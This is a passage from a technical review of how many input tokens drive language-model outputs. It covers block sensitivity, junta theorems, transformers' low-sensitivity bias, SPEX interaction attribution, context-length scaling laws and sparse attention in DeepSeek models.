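Hahn and colleagues generated replacement text with XLNet, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, and drew ten samples per block. They got most labels from RoBERTa, another language model, fine-tuned for the task. For the grammar tasks, they used a parser and the language model GPT-2 to get the labels.

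Computing the score exactly would require trying every set of words, and a 20-word sentence has more than a million. The search covered only runs of up to eight neighbouring tokens and combinations of larger segments, which is at most 8n + 256 sets for a sentence of n tokens, or 416 when n is 20. The scores are therefore lower bounds. On 20 short reviews where a full search was feasible, the restriction lowered the average score from 1.59 to 1.35, but the restricted and full scores had a correlation of 0.95.

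Most simple text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film or product review is favourable, scored below 3. The highest averages came from RTE (whether one passage implies another), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and WSC (what a pronoun refers to). QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, is also a paraphrase task but scored about as low as the film reviews.

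In one RTE example, the premise describes Steve Jobs resigning after an attack by other Apple executives, and the hypothesis is that he worked for Apple. The models found five separate blocks that could each break the implication, such as the name in the premise or the company in the hypothesis. Any junta that computes this label must have at least five relevant positions.

Hahn and colleagues then compared each task's average block sensitivity with how well models perform on it. They measured performance as the share of errors a model removed compared with always guessing the most common label. Across tasks, average block sensitivity correlated at −0.71 with this error reduction for a bag-of-embeddings model, which averages one vector per word and ignores word order. The correlation was −0.82 for a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. The pretrained model RoBERTa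 showed almost no correlation (−0.05). They conjecture that a model learns the highly sensitive operations that language tasks share during pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to add a low-sensitivity classifier. If so, a label may be a simple function of the model's internal variables even where it is a complicated function of the words.

Because RoBERTa supplied most of the labels, the high scores could have reflected its mistakes on odd sentences. To check, Hahn and colleagues had people relabel the replacements for 60 film reviews and 30 RTE items. Scores from human labels correlated with the originals at 0.85 or higher. Human labels lowered the RTE scores, but they remained well above the review scores. In a second experiment, 30 people rewrote texts to change the label in as many separate places as they could. They found more places in RTE items than in reviews, even though they could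 edit only the premise of each RTE item. Both checks support the difference between these two tasks, but they don't cover the other 13.

### Few relevant words or many redundant ones

The score would be low if a few words decided the label, but also if many words supported the same label, because the label would then stay the same when a few of them were replaced.

Suppose a review has 101 words, each favourable or unfavourable, and the label is their majority. If the words are independent coin flips, the total influence, which is the average number of words whose flip would change the label, is about 8. Now suppose each word is favourable with probability 70% in reviews by people who liked the film, and 30% in the rest. One-vote margins become so rare that this average falls to about 0.001, although the function is the same and all 101 words are still relevant. The function's block sensitivity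 on a typical review is now about 1, the same as if the label copied a single word.

A vote among 11 of these words, chosen in advance, would give the same label as the full vote for about 92% of reviews. In that sense the task is close to a junta. But any other 11 of the words would match the full vote equally often, so the task is equally close to more than 100 trillion juntas, and an interpretability tool would have no single correct set of inputs to find.

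Real film reviews show signs of this redundancy. In one of the review datasets, people labeled the sentiment of every phrase. Hahn and colleagues found that block sensitivity was higher when the phrases within a review disagreed. The "gorgeous" review has no negative phrases, whereas the "painfully funny" review has three positive phrases and five negative ones. Length didn't predict sensitivity once they took disagreement into account. A lack of disagreement doesn't always mean redundancy, though, since a review with a single opinion word has no disagreement either.

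They also prove that averaging keeps block sensitivity low. If a classifier averages one vector per word, each of length at most 1, and its output changes no faster than that average, its block sensitivity is at most 2, however long the text is and even if every word affects the output.

High scores are easier to interpret. On simple classification tasks, the score levelled off after very short sentences, but on the harder language tasks and on parsing it kept rising with length. Since a k-junta can't score above k, a rising score is evidence against a single small k for all sentence lengths.

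### Friedgut's junta theorem

For functions of bits, low sensitivity limits the number of variables, most strongly when sensitivity is low on every input. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu et al., 2025) cites a 2019 theorem by Huang that a yes-or-no function's degree is at most the square of its largest sensitivity on any input. If no input has more than three bits whose flip changes the output, the degree is at most 9. By the limit of k · 2^(k−1) given earlier, the function then has at most 9 × 256 = 2,304 relevant variables. The text scores can't support this argument because they are averages, and a function with low average sensitivity can still have high sensitivity on rare inputs.

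Friedgut's theorem (1998) needs only the average. For a total influence of at most M and an error of ε, *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's* (Keller and Lifshitz, 2017) gives the size of the approximating junta as O(2^(M/ε)) variables. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) includes a proof that keeps every variable whose influence exceeds a threshold δ. The influences add up to at most M, so at most M/δ variables remain, but δ must be exponentially small in M/ε to keep the error small.

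With a total influence M of 3 and an error ε of 10%, 2^(M/ε) is 2³⁰, or about a billion variables, before any constant factor. *Edge-isoperimetric inequalities and influences* gives a version with the explicit bound M · exp(M/2ε), apart from a correction that shrinks with the error, which comes to about 10 million variables. Neither bound rules anything out for a text of a few hundred words, because both are far larger than that.

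A better proof couldn't remove the exponential in general. One counterexample is the Tribes function on 7,100 bits in 710 groups of ten, which outputs "true" if at least one group is all true. All the bits have equal influence, yet their total influence is only about 6.9. *Influence as soft sparsity* notes that the total for Tribes grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?* (Kelman, Kindler and colleagues, 2019) points out that Friedgut's theorem becomes useless if total influence grows any faster than that.

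Weighted votes are an exception: *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) proves that the number of variables needed to approximate one to within error ε is at most the square of its total influence times a polynomial in 1/ε. If reviews were weighted votes on independent words, a low score would be good evidence that a few words determine the label of most reviews. A simple majority vote over many independent words would not have a low score.

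But Friedgut's theorem assumes uniformly random bits, and the words of a review aren't independent. In the 101-word example, dependence alone cut the average sensitivity from 8 to 0.001. *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (2010) allows inputs with many possible values, as words have, but still requires them to be independent. Its conclusion is also weaker, because the approximating function is a "pseudo-junta", whose relevant variables may differ from input to input and are few only on average. This resembles per-input sparsity. For an influence of 3 and an error of 10%, the bound on the average number of relevant variables is e^(2.7 × 10¹⁹).

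### The low-sensitivity bias of transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, tend to learn low-sensitivity functions even when other functions would also fit the data. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that transformers with random weights already compute functions with lower sensitivity than those computed by LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network.

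Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to the architecture. A transformer layer averages information over n positions, so changing one bit usually shifts the result by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to magnify these shifts. Layer normalisation, which divides values by their spread, can do this when the spread is close to zero, but then a slight change to the weights makes the calculation fail. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for long inputs and wide networks, the average error caused by tiny random changes to the weights is at least about the total influence divided by n. This ratio is 1 for parity, but it falls towards zero as n grows for majority and for a function that copies the first bit.

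They also trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The networks learned functions with lower total influence than the true ones.

Vasudeva and colleagues built a task that a network could solve perfectly either by using a rare token that matched the label or by taking a majority vote among common tokens. When each input had three rare tokens and the vote was 3 to 2, a small attention model relied on the rare tokens. When there was one rare token and the vote was 12 to 5, it relied on the vote. In both cases it learned the less sensitive rule, even though that rule used many more tokens in the second case, so this bias towards low sensitivity is not a bias towards juntas.

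The same paper compares RoBERTa with LSTMs trained from scratch on two of the earlier paraphrase tasks. RoBERTa's sensitivity was 0.002 on MRPC and 0.03 on QQP, against 0.15 and 0.09 for the LSTM. These figures measure how often noise added to one word's vector changes the prediction, so they aren't comparable with block sensitivity. RoBERTa was less sensitive on MRPC than on QQP, the reverse of the order Hahn and colleagues found.

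A random transformer is unlikely to compute some of the simplest juntas. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has inputs on which no single flip changes the output. Flipping the first bit always changes the output of a function that copies it, and flipping any of three fixed bits always changes their parity, so a random transformer almost surely computes neither function. The theorem doesn't rule out majority or an AND of three bits. On half of all inputs, no single flip changes the AND.

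The result applies only to very long inputs. For a network with the width and depth of the language model LLaMA 7B, the formula gives about N⁵⁹ such inputs of length N. That is more than the total number of inputs of that length until N reaches about 535, so the result can't apply to shorter ones. Kövér and colleagues found that trained transformers do learn to copy the first bit at moderate lengths.

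Noise makes the bias more harmful. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed labels from clean bits, flipped some of the bits at random, and trained transformers to predict the labels from the noisy bits. The networks recovered sparse parities and majorities of an odd number of bits, but typically failed on 3,200 random juntas. For most functions, the best predictor on noisy inputs is simpler than the true rule. For example, if the label is an AND of three bits and the flip rate is 25%, then even when all three observed bits are true, the probability that the clean bits were all true is only 0.75³, or 42%, so the best guess is always "false". Parity and odd majority are exceptions, because the true rule is still the best predictor under noise. A researcher who tested only those two would overestimate how well transformers recover juntas from noisy data. Peters,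 Deng and colleagues caution that the effect requires fairly high noise rates, which natural datasets may not have.

### Code, mathematics and multi-step reasoning

None of these studies measures block sensitivity for code, mathematics or multi-step reasoning. RoBERTa could do most of the 15 tasks from 2021 about as well as people, so the block sensitivity of those tasks is a poor guide to that of the harder tasks current models perform.

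Two papers give reasons to expect higher scores. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) discusses a path-finding task in which changing one token of the question completely changes the answer. *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* (2025) classes arithmetic and symbolic computation as high-sensitivity tasks that transformers can handle, and studies QR code decoding as an intermediate case. But mathematical questions vary. The last digit alone determines whether a 20-digit number is even, but divisibility by 9 depends on all 20 digits.

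Written intermediate steps can also make a sensitive task easier. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to output the running parity after each bit, so each step needed only the previous result and the next bit. The solution remained robust to small weight changes even for inputs of about 300 bits. A model that writes out its reasoning might therefore solve a highly sensitive problem through low-sensitivity steps. To detect this, researchers would have to measure the sensitivity of the steps as well as that of the final answer.

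The method also needs accurate labels. When Hahn and colleagues labeled RTE with the BiLSTM, which did no better than chance on that task, instead of RoBERTa, every input scored about 0.5. For many problems in code and mathematics, a program can now compute the correct answer to each altered version. Choosing the alterations is harder, because the score depends on which changes count as plausible, and there is no obvious natural distribution of replacements for one line of a program or one number in a proof.

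## How many combinations of words drive a language model's answer

SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, measure how words combine in one prompt at a time, which block sensitivity does not show. Both methods hide random parts of the prompt, record the model's output, and write it as a Fourier expansion in which each variable indicates whether one part is visible or hidden.

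### One prompt under many masks

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) divide a prompt into n parts, which can be words, sentences or image patches. A mask is a choice of which parts to hide. For each mask on a text prompt, they replace the hidden parts with a token that stands for an unknown word, run the model, and record one number. For film reviews, this number is the model's score for "positive". For questions with written answers, it measures how likely the model is to produce the answer it gave to the full prompt.

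For a fixed prompt divided into n parts, the output is a function of n bits, each +1 if its part is visible and −1 if hidden. This function has a Fourier expansion with up to 2ⁿ terms. The order of a term is the number of parts in it.

Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Hiding "never" turns the model's score from positive to negative. To see what the expansion does with this, suppose that the score is 3 for the full sentence, −2 without "never", −1 without "fails", and 1 without either. If a is the bit for "never" and b the bit for "fails", then

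score = 0.25 + 0.75a + 0.25b + 1.75ab

Each term's squared weight measures how much of the variation it accounts for. The pair accounts for 1.75² = 3.06 out of 3.69, or 83%, and the two single words account for the other 17%. A method that gives each word one weight would make both "never" and "fails" positive, as Kang and colleagues found standard methods do. It would also predict −0.75 for the sentence without either word, whose actual score is 1.

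They measure the quality of a shortened expansion by its R², the share of the output's variation across random masks that the expansion reproduces. In this example, the single-word terms alone have an R² of 0.17.

### Finding the large terms

A 300-word review contains about 20 billion sets of five words, too many to test one by one. SPEX avoids this by choosing its masks in regularly structured batches of 256. The outputs from one batch give 256 sums, and each term of the full expansion contributes to exactly one of them. If the expansion has 100 large terms, about two-thirds of them will each be the only large term in a sum.

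To identify such a term, SPEX repeats the batch with a fixed set of words switched in every mask, from visible to hidden or the reverse. The term changes sign if it contains an odd number of the switched words. For a 300-word review, SPEX uses 45 different sets, so each term produces a pattern of 45 signs. The sets come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can identify the words in the term even if smaller terms have corrupted some signs. It subtracts each term it finds from the other sums, which can expose more terms.

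For a 300-word review, SPEX uses three such structures, each with 45 switched batches and one unswitched batch, which takes 3 × 46 × 256 = 35,328 runs of the model. The number of runs grows slowly with length, to 43,008 for a 1,000-word review.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. An exact formula converts the trees into a Fourier expansion, and ProxySPEX keeps the largest terms. On film reviews and image captions, it matched SPEX's fit with about a tenth as many runs. It was only roughly three to five times faster, because fitting the trees also takes time.

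The trees have a weakness that SPEX lacks. A tree tests for one word at a time, choosing a test that immediately improves its predictions. In the example, testing for "never" helps, so the tree can go on to find the pair. If two words mattered only in combination, as in an XOR, testing for either one alone wouldn't help. Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees do badly on artificial functions made of ten random five-part terms, with none of the smaller terms contained in them.

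### The size of the expansions

Kang and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model, for the reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for two question-answering tasks, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic based on a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table compares SPEX with LIME, a standard method that gives each part of the input a single weight.

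| Task | Parts in the prompt | Average terms found by SPEX | R², SPEX | R², LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

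The expansions for the shortest reviews are not very sparse, since SPEX used on average 37% of all possible terms. For longer reviews it found fewer terms, but the fit was also worse. SPEX has the same number of sums at every length, so it may miss more terms when the expansion has more of them. The model therefore doesn't necessarily combine fewer words in long reviews.

In reviews of 256 to 511 words, combinations also add less than the examples suggest. Single-word weights alone give an R² of 0.62, and SPEX, which adds combinations, raises it to 0.76. Most of what either method can reproduce is therefore a sum of individual words' contributions. In HotpotQA prompts with 8 to 15 sentences, however, combinations more than double the R².

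Kang and colleagues report that most large terms involve fewer than five parts. They therefore set SPEX to handle terms of up to about five parts, so its results can't show that larger terms are absent. Many larger terms could contribute to the missing 24% of the variation in long reviews. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) also finds sparse and mostly low-order expansions when it applies SPEX to functions that score proteins, but it sets the same limit.

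Butler and colleagues found that, for reviews of 256 to 512 words, roughly the 200 largest terms fitted the model's output about as well as the trees' full expansion did. This is a lower standard than reproducing the output perfectly.

### Two hundred terms and how many words

With 256 words, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible terms, or about 10⁷⁷, so 200 is a tiny fraction. The answer could still depend on many words. The 200 terms could all be combinations of the same eight words, which have 256 subsets, or they could be 200 different single words. Neither paper reports how many distinct words the terms contain. Single-word weights perform well on reviews, which suggests dozens of words rather than eight.

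The variables are also specific to one prompt. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the largest three-sentence term that SPEX found contained exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Another question would need sentences in other positions, so the sparsity holds for each input separately, whereas a junta depends on the same few variables for every input.

Butler and colleagues also found that large terms tend to be nested, as in a staircase function. They removed one part at a time from each large term and checked whether the smaller term was also large. For a term with "never", "fails" and "impress", this means checking the three pairs. On average, more than 80% of the smaller terms were also large. The same measure gives 71% for the staircase x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 with a constant added.

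However, single words raise this average automatically, because a single word's only direct subset is the empty set, whose term, the constant, is almost always large. Suppose the 200 largest terms are the constant, 120 single words and 79 pairs, and only one word of each pair is among the 120. The rate is then (121 + 79 × ½)/200, or about 80%, even though half of the pairs' direct subsets are missing. Butler and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which requires every subset of a term to be large. It fell as they included more terms, but remained high.

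Butler and colleagues got this result from 20 samples of reviews and image captions, running SPEX until R² exceeded 0.9, well above the 0.76 it averaged on long reviews in the earlier tests. This threshold favours outputs with few, low-order terms. Outputs dominated by single words would meet it easily and then score high on nesting. The success of ProxySPEX is better evidence of nesting, because its trees do badly when terms aren't nested. ProxySPEX also beat single-part weights on DROP and HotpotQA, where Butler and colleagues had not measured nesting directly.

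Even an AND of three words is fully nested, since its expansion has a term for every subset of those words. Nesting therefore doesn't require anything like grammar or levels of meaning.

### Interactions written as ANDs

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has studied the same masked outputs since before SPEX, but writes them as sums of ANDs. Each AND, which the group calls an interaction, adds its effect only when all of its parts are visible. The "never fails" example becomes

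score = 1 − 2·[never] − 3·[fails] + 7·[never and fails]

where a bracket equals 1 if its words are visible and 0 otherwise. Both single words now have negative weights, whereas both were positive in the Fourier expansion. The two formulas agree on every mask, so the sign of a word's contribution depends on the way of writing the function.

Sparsity also depends on which expansion is used. An AND of ten words is one term in Zhang's form and 1,024 terms in the Fourier expansion, while parity takes one Fourier term but needs an AND term for every subset of the words.

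Ren, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, reported that a few interactions reproduce a network's outputs on all masked versions of an input. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, then proved that the number of large interactions is limited under three conditions:

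- No interaction involves more than some fixed number of parts.
- The average output rises as more parts become visible.
- The average output does not fall too steeply as parts disappear. For example, hiding half of the parts might at most halve it.

The experiments tested three language models with up to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences, masking ten words in each. On average, between 29 and 51 of the 1,024 possible interactions were at least 5% as strong as the strongest one. The theorem's limit averaged between 184 and 293. Between 10% and 15% of the sentences violated the second condition, and these had more strong interactions, but still fewer than 100 on average.

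The theorem's limit becomes very large if positive and negative interactions nearly cancel, and the last two conditions can't prevent this because they apply only to averages over masks. The measured counts also don't establish whether an answer depends on few words or many, since 32 interactions could come from an arbitrary function of five words or from a function of ten.

Another difficulty is that redundant inputs can require many AND terms. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises sky if any one of several patches is blue. With ten patches, expressing this OR takes 1,023 AND terms. Zhang's group handles such cases by also allowing OR interactions, and *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) uses this option to make the interactions sparser. The counts are therefore small partly because the procedure is designed to reduce them.

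*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers masked words in multiple-choice questions and again found sparse interactions, and the largest 3% to 5% closely reproduced the outputs. But the interactions often changed when the researchers altered the prompt's format, such as by writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In the cases they illustrate, 60% to 80% of the large interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even though the model's answer stayed the same.

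Larger models were more stable, but even the most stable one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27 out of 2 for instability. That is equivalent to each interaction changing by a factor of about 4.5. Qin and colleagues conclude that the models' internal reasoning is unstable. The method could also cause part of the instability, since an interaction of ten words is a signed sum of 1,024 outputs. If each output shifted independently by a small amount, the interaction would typically shift by 32 times that amount. This would fit their finding that interactions with many words were the least stable. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier expansion partly because it doesn't magnify errors in this way.

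### Masked text and real text

SPEX and ProxySPEX measure their fit on texts with about half the words missing, unlike any review a person would write. In a 300-word review, nearly every random mask leaves between 115 and 185 words visible. An expansion with a high R² could therefore predict the model's output poorly on the full review, or on versions that differ from it by a few words. Replacing words with plausible alternatives, as Hahn and colleagues did for block sensitivity, would keep the text natural, but replacing half the words would produce a different review.

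One reply is that the expansions also work close to the original text. Kang and colleagues used them to choose a few parts of the full prompt to hide. On long inputs, hiding these parts changed the output more than hiding parts chosen by single-part methods.

A second reply is that a combination of words also mattered in a test on natural text, although the test covered only one prompt. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found a large four-word term containing both uses of "trolley" as well as "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing all four words with synonyms nearly eliminated the errors, while replacing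 only "trolley" had little effect.

The same puzzle shows that an expansion describes a model and not necessarily the task. Llama 3.2 3B was right about as rarely as GPT-4o mini, but SPEX found different terms for it, including one for "you haven't yet" in a sentence about stretching. Even a perfectly accurate model's expansion might not describe the task, because a review with half its words missing may have no correct label. Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that sparsity does come from the task, since they found it in many types of network trained on images, tables and three-dimensional shapes. They attribute it to these tasks requiring sensible answers when part of the input is hidden. But many types of network might also share a bias toward simple functions, so finding sparsity in all of them doesn't show that the tasks cause it.

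The count also depends on the choice of parts. If the parts are sentences, "never" and "fails" in "never fails" belong to the same part, so their interaction isn't counted. A HotpotQA answer that needs three sentences has a term of order 3, but if it needed all 20 words in each sentence, the term for words would have order 60. We therefore can't assume that the low orders found with sentences also hold for words. The tests by Zhang's group have a similar limitation, because they mask ten selected words and leave the rest of the text in place.

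None of these experiments tests a model that reasons at length before answering. In such a model, hiding a word could change the reasoning as well as the answer, and each run would take far more computation. At 5,000 tokens of reasoning per run, SPEX would need about 177 million tokens to analyse one 300-word prompt.

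## How much context next-word prediction uses

A language model is trained mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. This task provides a simple test for juntas over a whole body of text instead of one prompt. If the next token depended only on a fixed set of recent positions, say the last 20, the model's predictions would improve with more context up to 20 tokens and then stop improving.

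The test shows how far back the furthest relevant position is, but not how many positions are relevant. Suppose the next token depends only on the tokens 1 and 50 places back. The tokens in between can still help a model whose context is shorter than 50 tokens, because they are correlated with the token 50 places back, which the model can't read. Predictions could then improve steadily as the context grows to 50 tokens, even though only two positions matter.

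### Conditional entropy and token correlations

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how uncertainty about the next token falls as context grows. Their measure is conditional entropy:

H(n) = the average of −log Pr[next token | previous n tokens]

If eight next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and context that rules out four of them lowers it to 2. On average, more context can't raise the entropy. As n grows, H(n) approaches a floor H(∞), which is the uncertainty that no amount of context removes. The difference between them is the reducible uncertainty, and the paper assumes that it follows a power law:

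H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ)

Under a junta, the difference would reach zero at some n and stay there.

Counting can give H(n) only for very short contexts. With the paper's vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, there are 67 million possible contexts of two tokens and 4.5 × 10¹⁵ of four. The researchers therefore trained language models and used their loss, which is the average −log probability they gave the actual next token. The loss can't be lower than H(n), and for short contexts it settled on a stable curve as the training data increased. Several types of transformer and Mamba, a network of a different design, gave nearly the same curve, which suggests that the curve is a property of the text.

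The other statistic is the correlation between tokens at a distance n. For two tokens μ and ν,

C(μ, ν; n) = Pr[μ, with ν n places later] − Pr[μ] · Pr[ν]

Suppose "dog" makes up one token in 1,000 and "barked" one in 10,000. If they were unrelated, "barked" would come three places after "dog" at one position in 10 million. If it actually does so at one position in a million, the pair's entry in the matrix for n = 3 is the difference, 9 in 10 million. The full matrix has about 67 million entries, one for every pair of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues reduce it to its largest singular value, which measures the strongest single pattern of association in the matrix. They find that this value falls with distance roughly as n^(−β).

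### From correlations to the benefit of more data

The paper combines the two exponents to predict how fast a model's loss falls with the amount of training text. A training set of P tokens gives only an estimate of each correlation, with a sampling error proportional to 1/√P. A model can detect that tokens n places back matter only if the correlation n^(−β) is larger than this error, apart from constants. That requires

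P ∝ n^(2β)

With P training tokens, the usable context is therefore

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Now suppose that the model ignores everything beyond n* and makes nearly the best possible use of everything within it. Its loss is then close to H(n*), and the reducible part is proportional to (n*)^(−γ). Substituting for n* gives

loss − H(∞) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The assumption that the model uses this context well could easily fail, because a model might detect that distant tokens matter long before it learns how to use them. If the error within the usable context falls as P^(−δ), the total error falls at the slower of the rates P^(−δ) and P^(−γ/(2β)), so the formula holds only when δ is larger than γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues call this condition fast learning. They tested it for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss at every length approached its floor faster than P^(−γ/(2β)). This check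 is only approximate, because they had to estimate each floor from the same data by choosing the value that made the curve closest to a power law.

### Measurements on stories and Wikipedia

The researchers used TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
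| Correlation exponent, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Reducible uncertainty removed by doubling the context | 20% | 17% |
| Data needed to double the usable context | 3.4 times as much | 3.7 times as much |
| Predicted exponent for loss against data, γ/(2β) | 0.185 (0.172–0.198) | 0.141 (0.116–0.166) |
| Exponent in trained models, eight smallest datasets | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |

For TinyStories, doubling the context reduces the reducible uncertainty by 20% (a factor of 2^(−0.325) = 0.80). Increasing the context from 1 token to 16 reduces the reducible uncertainty by 59%. Doubling the usable context requires 3.4 times as much data (2^(2 × 0.88)). Ten times as much data extends the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and lowers the reducible loss by 35%.

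The predictions agree with the trained models, although nobody adjusted γ or β to fit the models' loss curves. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths should coincide after the data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They mostly did, but for a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured value. A β of 0.65 would give an exponent of 0.25 for loss against data, much higher than the one observed.

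The percentages for context are less certain than the small error ranges suggest. For WikiText, γ comes from only the first three points of the entropy curve, because the dataset was too small for the rest to settle. The WikiText β describes distances up to 32 tokens, after which the correlations follow a different power law. For both collections, the researchers fitted γ to the loss itself without subtracting the floor, H(∞). If H(∞) is a large part of the loss, each doubling of context removes more than 20% or 17% of the reducible uncertainty.

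Cagnetta and colleagues also note that their tests cover a small range. Their GPT-2-style models had 98 million to 600 million parameters, and even the largest datasets gave a usable context of only a few tens of tokens. They leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. At the TinyStories rate, extending the usable context from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much data.

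### What kind of structure fits the curves

The results count against a junta on the last few tokens, because prediction kept improving as context grew, over the whole range that the researchers could measure reliably. The results don't rule out a junta whose furthest position is a hundred or a thousand tokens back. A short window can also be a fair approximation, since halving the context in TinyStories raises the reducible uncertainty by only a quarter.

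Per-input sparsity fits the entropy curves well. Each prediction might depend on very few tokens whose positions vary, as in the address function. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) describes an artificial text of this kind, the Santa Fe process. Each token consists of a number and a bit, such as "17: 1". A coin flip sets each number's bit, which then stays the same throughout the text, so 17 always comes with 1. One earlier mention of 17 is enough to predict its bit, but that mention may be any distance back. A longer context helps because it is more likely to contain one.

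This process can reproduce the entropy curve of TinyStories. If the number k is drawn with probability proportional to k^(−1.48), each doubling of context removes 20% of the reducible uncertainty. The resulting text has only look-ups and no hierarchy, so a power law in the entropy is not by itself evidence of hierarchy.

The simplest Santa Fe process doesn't match the other measurements, though. Reordering its tokens doesn't change their probability, so the correlation between two tokens is the same at every distance, whereas in real text it falls with distance. Dębowski also quotes a formula for this process in which the loss falls as quickly with training data as the uncertainty falls with context. For TinyStories, that would mean an exponent of 0.325, well above the 0.173 to 0.185 in the table. A more realistic look-up process would at least have to make recent topics more likely to recur.

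Fast learning is better evidence for hierarchy. Doubling the context length squares the number of possible contexts, yet the model needs only 3.4 times the data to use the longer context. A learner that treated each context as a separate case would need far more. Text must therefore contain regularities that carry over from one context to another, and hierarchical structure is a plausible source of them, as in the Random Hierarchy Model. Shallow networks did badly on data from that model, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect such networks to learn slowly from real text too, but this expectation is based on artificial tasks.

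Structures other than hierarchy could also make learning fast. If each earlier token raised or lowered the probability of each next token by an amount that didn't depend on the other earlier tokens, the number of quantities to learn would grow only in proportion to the context length. Fast learning is therefore evidence for hierarchy over arbitrary dependence on many tokens, but not over every simpler rule.

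### Models that read selected tokens

Sparse attention provides evidence from much longer texts. In a standard transformer, each attention layer lets every token draw information from all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. Sparse attention limits each token to a selection of those earlier tokens. If a model loses little accuracy this way, each step of its computation needs few tokens.

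*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes such a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In each layer, a small scoring component compares the current token with every earlier one, and the main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. In a context of 128K tokens, that is one token in 64. DeepSeek built the model from V3.1-Terminus, which uses full attention, and changed nothing else in the architecture. It found no substantial loss of performance on short or long tasks. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the experimental release scored four points higher than V3.1-Terminus.

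The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the sparse model was trained on about 944 billion additional tokens, which could have made up for some loss from the selection. Even so, the result would be hard to explain if each step needed most of the context.

The next generation, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is harder to interpret because it combines two kinds of layers. Some merge groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries and then select among them, while others attend to the whole context in a more compressed form. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller version, V4-Flash, has 21 layers that select 512 entries each and 20 that attend to the whole context at 128-to-1 compression. Tokens outside the selection can still contribute through the compressed layers, so this model's accuracy doesn't show that the selected entries are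 enough.

Its successor, V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) released in September 2026, no longer has layers that read the whole compressed context. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes 40 layers, of which the first two read only a window of recent tokens. The other 38 layers each read such a window and 512 selected entries, in contexts of up to a million tokens. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash, but it is also larger and was trained on more data. An entry can summarise several tokens, so 512 entries may represent more than 512 tokens.

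### Why a limit in each layer doesn't limit the answer

A model that reads few tokens in each layer can still produce an answer that depends on every token in its context. If each position reads only itself and one earlier position per layer, the last of eight positions can combine all eight tokens after three layers, as in a binary tree. If each position selects 2,048 tokens per layer, two layers allow up to 2,048², or about 4.2 million, paths back to earlier tokens, which is more than the number of tokens in a 128K context. The selection therefore limits how many tokens a position reads per layer (its local arity), but not the number of relevant variables.

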